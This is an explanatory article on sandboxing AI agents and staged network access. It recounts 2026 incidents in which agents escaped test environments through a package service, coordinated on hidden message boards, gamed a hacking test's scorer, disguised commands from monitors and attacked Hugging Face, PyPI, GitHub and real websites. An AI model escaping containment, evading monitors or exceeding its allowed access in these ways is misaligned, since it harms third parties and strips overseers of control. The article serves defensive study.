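# Isolating AI systems before deployment and connecting them to networks in stages

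## What does it mean to isolate an AI system and connect it in stages?

Isolating an AI system means using technical controls to limit who can reach it and what it can reach. Connecting it in stages, or staged access, means that the operator grants network access one step at a time and moves to the next step only after the system has passed checks at the current one. Both ideas come from ordinary computer security, where administrators run untrusted programs in closed environments. They became urgent for AI when companies began to build agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a browser over many steps to complete a task. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents in a closed environment when they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI responded with a new security architecture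 for its research systems.

### The parts of the system

A frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so they have many files to guard for a single model. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto servers with specialised chips. The servers take in text and produce text, and nothing further happens unless another program acts on the output.

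That other program is the agent software. By the definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cyber-defence agency, an agent system typically consists of at least one model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most other sources write AI.)

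Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent software sends the request, with some of the program's code, to the servers that run the model. The model produces text that includes a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The agent software runs the command in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside from affecting anything outside. The output goes back to the model as more text, and the loop repeats. On the fourth pass, the tests fail because the sandbox lacks a software package that the program needs. The agent has to get the package, usually from a public registry on the internet.

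In this arrangement, the model stays outside the sandbox. With *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of free tools from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model and the controlling program both run outside, and only commands go in. So if an agent is reported to have "escaped its sandbox", its commands are taking effect where the operator did not intend them to, but its weights may not have moved.

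The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. It relies on shared services too, such as a package store or a cache of web pages, which many agents may use at the same time. In May 2026, the cyber-defence agency CISA and partners in four other countries issued guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). A summary by the law firm Reed Smith lists permissions, memory and external data sources as parts of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. This longer list is useful for isolation because something can enter or leave through every item on it.

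### Two directions of risk

One danger is that an outsider, or an employee with more access than the job needs, may copy the model's weights or tamper with them. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the American research institute RAND, lists replication of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks as possible results. RAND also grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers it should withstand. Developers can do little about a stolen copy, since they can't switch it off or update it.

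Another danger is that an agent reaches outside systems it was never meant to touch. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish what they call control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the part the AI system plays. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. In a cybersecurity incident, as US law has long defined it, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. A control incident can also happen without hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment.

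Defences against one danger do little against the other. RAND sensibly recommends encrypting the weights in storage, but this has no effect on an agent with an open route to the internet, because the agent's commands don't need to access the weights file. Similarly, even an excellent sandbox won't prevent an engineer who can download a checkpoint from stealing the weights.

A single event can involve both directions, with an attacker's text coming in and the user's data going out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, gives the example of a bug report that contains a hostile instruction. The agent reads the report, follows the instruction and sends a piece of the project's history to a stranger's server. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The US agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, since somebody instructed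 the action, but the operator's remedy is much the same either way, which is to leave the data no route out. Agents might also copy weights themselves, and the agencies ask operators to pay particular attention to any channel that would allow it.

### Walls, doors and what lies behind the doors

Most of these defences apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The coding agent needs to read and change one project, so it should not have access to the company's payroll records or the key used to publish the finished program to customers.

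UK AISI rates isolation along three axes, and a sandbox can be strong on one and weak on another. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps that code from escaping onto the host machine. Network isolation controls contact with other systems, including the internet.

Host isolation is mostly a choice between containers and virtual machines. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine and its other containers, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still break through another layer to reach the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs one untrusted workload. The British institute offers containers as the easy way to start and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

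Even if the sandbox is secure, the coding agent still needs its package, and the request for it has to leave the sandbox. Such outgoing traffic is called egress. The operator could allow all of it, which is simple, but then a hostile instruction could direct the agent to any destination. An allowlist permits only named destinations. Codex has a ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains for coding work, and an operator can also limit requests to the kinds that read data rather than send it. This restricts the agent, but the list includes github.com, where anyone can publish files, and an allowlist does not check the content that comes back.

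A gateway is a service through which all permitted traffic must pass, so that the operator can inspect, record or block it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with a monitored gateway for any remaining access. For software packages, the gateway is often an internal mirror. The sandbox requests a package from the mirror, which fetches it from the public registry and keeps a copy. The sandbox has no internet connection of its own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had this design before July 2026.

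The mirror, however, has an internet connection. If a flaw in the mirror lets a sandbox make it fetch arbitrary addresses, the sandbox is effectively online too. A setting marked "internet: off" describes only what a workload can reach directly. Operators need to know its transitive reach, which is everything it can reach either directly or by making another service act for it.

Codex's cloud version instead installs packages before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that installs them with the network on. The system then removes the secrets that setup needed, and the agent starts work offline unless the customer has chosen otherwise. This suits jobs where somebody knows in advance which packages are needed, but it does not help an agent that discovers partway through that one is missing. A malicious package installed during setup will also still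 be there when the agent starts.

An air gap is stricter than these measures because it allows no network connection between an environment and outside networks. An offline sandbox in a cloud data centre is not air-gapped, because it runs on a networked machine and only software separates it from the network. Real air gaps are expensive. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would more or less require a company to move its research groups into them. He doubted that the security gain would justify the cost for a company that did it alone.

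### Monitoring is a connection too

Operators also want a record of what an agent did. A record kept only inside the sandbox is of little use, since the agent may be able to delete it and it may vanish when the sandbox closes. Operators therefore need to send the logs to a collector, a server that stores them and makes them searchable. OpenAI ships Codex with log export off, to keep local runs self-contained. To turn it on, a team enters the collector's address and, in OpenAI's sample settings, an access token. This adds a destination to which the machine can send data and a secret that could leak.

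The collector is an ordinary computer that may well take data from thousands of sandboxes. An agent that can write to it can try to flood it with junk, plant false entries or attack its software. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI's systems in July 2026 could read 956 stored secrets, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Reading credentials is not the same as disabling the monitoring, but it does show that the monitoring system was not completely isolated from the agents.

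OpenAI's technical report on the incident also contains some reassuring evidence. It describes agents that tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs, mainly to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts the company observed changed what its graders and monitors finally received.

Collecting the record from outside the sandbox helps. The British toolkit sends every command in from outside, so it can log the commands without connecting the sandbox to a collector. But a program can do many things that never appear in its output, and the output still has to leave the sandbox. UK AISI acknowledges that agents may one day use that return path to attack the controlling program. Monitors can also fail. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies want operators to have a shutdown policy ready for monitor outages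 or tampering.

### When in a model's life the connections begin

Developers connect a model to networks gradually, and they start before its release.

| Stage | What happens | Connection that first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | The model learns from stored data | Links among the developer's own servers and storage |
| Training with tools | The model practises tasks by issuing commands | Sandboxes, package services, sometimes web access |
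| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do, sometimes with safeguards off | Test targets, on top of the same shared services |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff use the model for their own work | Company code, documents and staff credentials |
| Limited release | Selected customers use the model | Requests from outside the company; customers' data and tools |
| General release | Anyone can use the model | Requests from strangers, attackers among them |

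RAND places the change at deployment, when a model leaves controlled development and its links to outside networks make it a prime target. This is right for attacks through the public interface, but weights can be stolen earlier, as soon as there is a checkpoint worth stealing. The danger the model poses to outside systems begins at the stage in the table's second row, when a program first carries out commands the model has written.

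In OpenAI's training runs of May 2026, waiting until just before deployment to isolate the models would have been too late. The company's research sandboxes gave agents a usable computer, which could include a command line, a browser and a way to install packages, depending on the task. Some agents' tasks depended on files they could not get. According to OpenAI, agents began to leave notes for one another on the internal package service, using a shared credential they had been given for fetching packages. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. That day, in a research workload that did have web access, other agents used access tokens that strangers had left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face, so models still in research had written to another company's system.

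Research models also tend to run with fewer safeguards than released ones, which come with filters, standing instructions and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack these. After the July incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with Codex's production software and instructions cut the rate to under one percent of the baseline. This is OpenAI's own figure from a single evaluation, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. If the figure is even roughly right, the same weights are much more dangerous in research use than in the released product.

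More capable models can also be harder to contain. In an account of testing a later model before release, OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while the new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it. A sandbox may therefore have contained last year's model partly because that model gave up.

Developers cannot simply take the tools away, because a model learns to use a browser or a command line by practising with one. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN says that thousands of researchers are also constantly creating and changing the environments in which training runs. Developers can, however, replace the live internet with something safer. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting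 off internet access for frontier model training*). Its models now practise on cached and simulated web content.

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models for runs in its research clusters that could execute code, whether or not anyone planned to release the model. Before the incident, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every training or inference workload that used tools.

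## How did OpenAI's agents leave an isolated test environment in 2026?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent attacks a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and has to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI used the test to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it switched off the filters that stop its released products from helping with attacks. One of the two models involved in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale to customers with its usual safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release.

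### The intended design

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network from outside it. The container had no direct route to the internet and got its software from an internal package service that ran on JFrog's Artifactory. If a task needed web pages, OpenAI could add a web cache that fetched them under central rules. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools.

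OpenAI also meant these agents to work alone and did not give them its tool for sharing a job between agents.

This design let an agent reach only one or two services, which OpenAI ran itself. But the package service had its own internet connection. Many runs also logged in to it with the same credential, which let them write files as well as fetch them.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the documents, but failed and left a stray file behind. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note on the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day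 and began adding their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI admits in its summary of the incident that the people who led the security response in July did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

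On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in the way the package service renewed access tokens, and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They could soon run their own commands on the service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside its research network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

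This decision looks terrible in hindsight, but a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and the port sweep alone might well have been part of an agent's honest attempt at its task. The message board is harder to excuse, because no task called for one and OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately.

The agents then overloaded the package service, which went down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with unauthorized plug-ins and changed settings. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went live early on 6 July, without the shared credential and with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

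### From the rebuild to Hugging Face

The rebuilt service still had its own internet connection. OpenAI's log shows three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it on 6 July, less than twelve hours after the service came back. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an attempt succeeded, and an agent opened a public bug-tracking page.

By that evening, agents had a new message board too. The rebuild had erased the old notes, and agents had to find another place in the service to leave text. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was running, and wiping the server did not undo what the model had learned.

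The best counts of the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by METR, which evaluates AI models, with the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

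On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same. The second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service.

Once outside, agents broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in the Hugging Face servers that process uploaded datasets, first to read stored secrets and then to run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset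 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. The last agent action it recorded was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Many of the agents' runs had already stopped on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI is unlikely to have stopped them because of the attack, since it says it noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July.

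According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions online. METR reviewed the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they did so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They already had the answers, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the review for Redwood, writes that this took them under four hours. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had and passed.

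Securing the answer key would not have removed the agents' reason to break out. They wanted information about the test itself, and they had guessed wrongly about where it was and whether it mattered.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July.

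On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of identities linked to the package service. By then, agents were deep inside OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster and created entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. While cleaning up, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public the next day.

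On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also moved the research workloads into virtual machines and removed the package service from them. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July, it shut down a checkpoint from the same family that it had missed.

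### Why the isolation failed

The package service was the most important weakness because it gave agents a way around the direct network block, which held when an agent tested it on 9 July. Fixing individual flaws was not enough, because agents got out through the service both before and after the rebuild. There is good evidence for the flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, links to JFrog's release notes, which list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. If one product can have eight unknown vulnerabilities, an operator should assume that there is a ninth and ask what an agent could reach through it.

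The shared credential made things easier for the agents. It let them start the first message board without an exploit, and any run that held it could use the same trick to turn it into an administrator credential. But it was probably not decisive, because OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

Shared writable storage did more harm. OpenAI gave each run its own container to keep the runs independent, but every agent could leave text in the package service for the others to read, so one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The storage also remained after the runs ended. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found signing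 keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used them to gain administrator access again.

Many of the agents' tasks may have had no solution, which gave them a reason to look for a way out. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task may still be possible, though, and agents with hard tasks also work for longer, which gives them more time to come across the board. OpenAI did find that agents with more room to reason joined the board more often. But METR reports that the agents who went looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

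Training had also taught the research model that breaking the rules can earn a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time stamp on a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine running the site, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later found in a review that this kind of probing became more common as a training run went on.

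The reduced safeguards are partly defensible, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. However, OpenAI also did not run its monitors on these evaluations. These monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and they could have done so without interfering with the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly, but OpenAI was assessing its own system after it knew what to look for.

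Finally, OpenAI was slow to act on warnings its staff had seen in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first internet access through the package service. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its summary of the same day that they "should" have. "Should" is right, because stopping the run on 27 June and keeping it stopped until someone understood the message board would probably have prevented the attack, even with every technical flaw still in place.

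### What outsiders could check

Hugging Face's timeline is the strongest check on OpenAI's account, because Hugging Face drew on its own platform's records and on logs it recovered from a sandbox the agents had used. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. These dates fit OpenAI's. But Hugging Face could see only the attack on itself and the route the agents took to get there, not what happened inside OpenAI in May and June.

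METR and Redwood had more access to internal information, on terms set by OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at the company and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they write that the report discloses any important redactions. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

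| Part of the account | Support from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own records, as Schneier quotes them |
| The July message board and the number of agents | METR, using data that OpenAI supplied |
| Flaws in the package service | JFrog's release notes, as Willison reports |
| The training runs of May and June | OpenAI's account alone |
| The decision of 27 June and the response of 5 July | OpenAI's account alone |
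| The figures of 198 tasks and 93% | OpenAI's account alone |
| The break-in to OpenAI's own network on 19 July | OpenAI's account alone |

The review casts some doubt on OpenAI's assurance that none of the tampering OpenAI observed changed what its graders and monitors received. METR found that agents had learned to disguise one command as another, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained at least one successful disguise, always on a small scale. Both statements can be true if the monitors receive a different record from the one the reviewers read, but otherwise OpenAI's assurance is too strong.

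A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. This is a fair demand for the next incident, because the review did not cover the decisions that most need an outside examination, those of late May, 27 June and 5 July.

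### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI spent August tightening controls on its research environment and paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its new network rules were meant to stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still found an indirect route to the internet.

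The agent's task was to identify who had written a blog post, using only a search tool and a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what happened, based on OpenAI's own report. The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent began to test its network access. A proxy blocked its direct attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the environment also had a DNS resolver, which turns domain names into numerical addresses, and a gap in filtering let the resolver reach the public internet. The agent used the resolver to ask the chatbot for the capital of France. After receiving the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from its task and four asked how to get wider access to the web.

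The harm was small. As in July, the weakness was a supporting service with a connection that the workload itself lacked. Detection was far better this time. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, which led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

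OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring largely did catch these attempts, but that was of limited use while the agent could keep sending questions. Training was already penalizing this behaviour, but the penalty had not yet taught the model to stop.

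OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again in its own tests. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that the company has since added blocking controls and restricted DNS queries. It will not resume training the model involved.

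## What happened when the boundary was missing or left open on purpose?

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents had to find a way past network controls. Other agents that year reached real companies and people without breaking out of anything. Some were in test environments that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Testers had deliberately given others internet access.

A commentary in SC Media warns against treating a misconfigured environment and a sandbox escape as the same problem. This is good advice, because a stronger sandbox does nothing about a connection that nobody knows is on. It also doesn't help when the operator wants the connection and the problem is how the agent uses it.

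### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That same day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have been online and stopped all its cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

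All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches for a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym, but these used a simulated network. They took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany released versions, but they still had their safety training.

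The most serious harm occurred because the fictional target company in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on.

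In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. It went to great lengths to open an account, and at one point tried to find money for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's own defences removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

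The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release. When it could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident in Irregular's environment, in which one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. This model had also been told it was offline. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates the incident to 29 July, but that is the day Irregular notified OpenAI, so the run must have been earlier.

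Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how Irregular missed the name. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a production database. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but this domain was little known and the check missed it. The instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within them. When a model left them, it was usually late in the run, often after hundreds of turns, when the logs were already full of legitimate attacks. Irregular was also working fast, since it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release.

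Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and says its customers' later disclosures all refer to the problem first made public on 30 July. That scenario explains the attacks on the website with the unlucky name, but not everything Anthropic found, because Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three had the open connection, but only one had the unlucky name. Irregular says a few customers were involved but doesn't name them, so its account doesn't establish whether models from Meta or Google were among those that attacked the site.

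### The incident that the July review missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts in July, but the search missed a set of runs that had also been online. The company found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the evaluator that had reviewed OpenAI's incident. In one run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. This exercise came from the same partner as the others.

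Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

All this work went into finding out which runs had been online. The commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment and the network policy actually in effect. With such a record, Anthropic and Irregular could have looked up the affected runs. But the record would have to be based on tests of the connection, because one copied from the planned settings would have listed "no internet" for all four incidents.

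### Did the models believe that they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). Claude had been told it was offline, so it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

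The revised view rests largely on resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

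Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model, which had looked like the best behaved of the three, did worse than in July. It continued to attack on most reruns, so it may have stopped originally by luck.

That result undercuts the suggestion in Anthropic's July account that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Better evidence of improvement now comes from a simulated copy of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

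The biased reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic was trying out. These monitors read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. This correctly explains how the models got online, and Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It is less convincing about what the models did next. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but strong hints that the targets were real made little difference to Mythos 5, so an operator would have been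 unwise to rely on a better prompt to stop it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking tests. Starting on 25 July, the institute tested seven models on the ranges in a total of 122 runs, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

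In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that AISI had not approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and planted instructions where it thought other people's AI tools might follow them. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which prevented harm there.

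As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found each other. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate on the challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it left behind. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible.

AISI found out because one agent had tried to get around GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

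The response was fast, but AISI was lucky that the agent chose a conspicuous route. Ordinary visits to GitHub would hardly have stood out in a test with open internet access, and nobody had built real-time monitoring for this evaluation. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

AISI partly blames its own test design. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its scope as the only way to solve the task. But that can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. However, Out-Law, a legal news service, reports from AISI's technical account that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

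The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider that decision soon enough. It has since announced tighter network controls and live monitoring.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The incidents so far all happened in hacking tests, where a model has instructions to attack something. On 9 October, Anthropic reported on tests and internal work in which Claude used live websites for ordinary tasks. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action from the report: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, getting around requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to avoid other limits.

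Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three cases. When Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, it finished its calculations by exploiting a flaw in a server script to run commands on the server. Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the map's server directly for data normally available only for a fee. Outside evaluations, while working for an Anthropic researcher, Mythos 5 also did something similar with a state agency's database.

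Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task because of a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Some cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, had instructions to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. This would have done no harm on a practice copy of the website.

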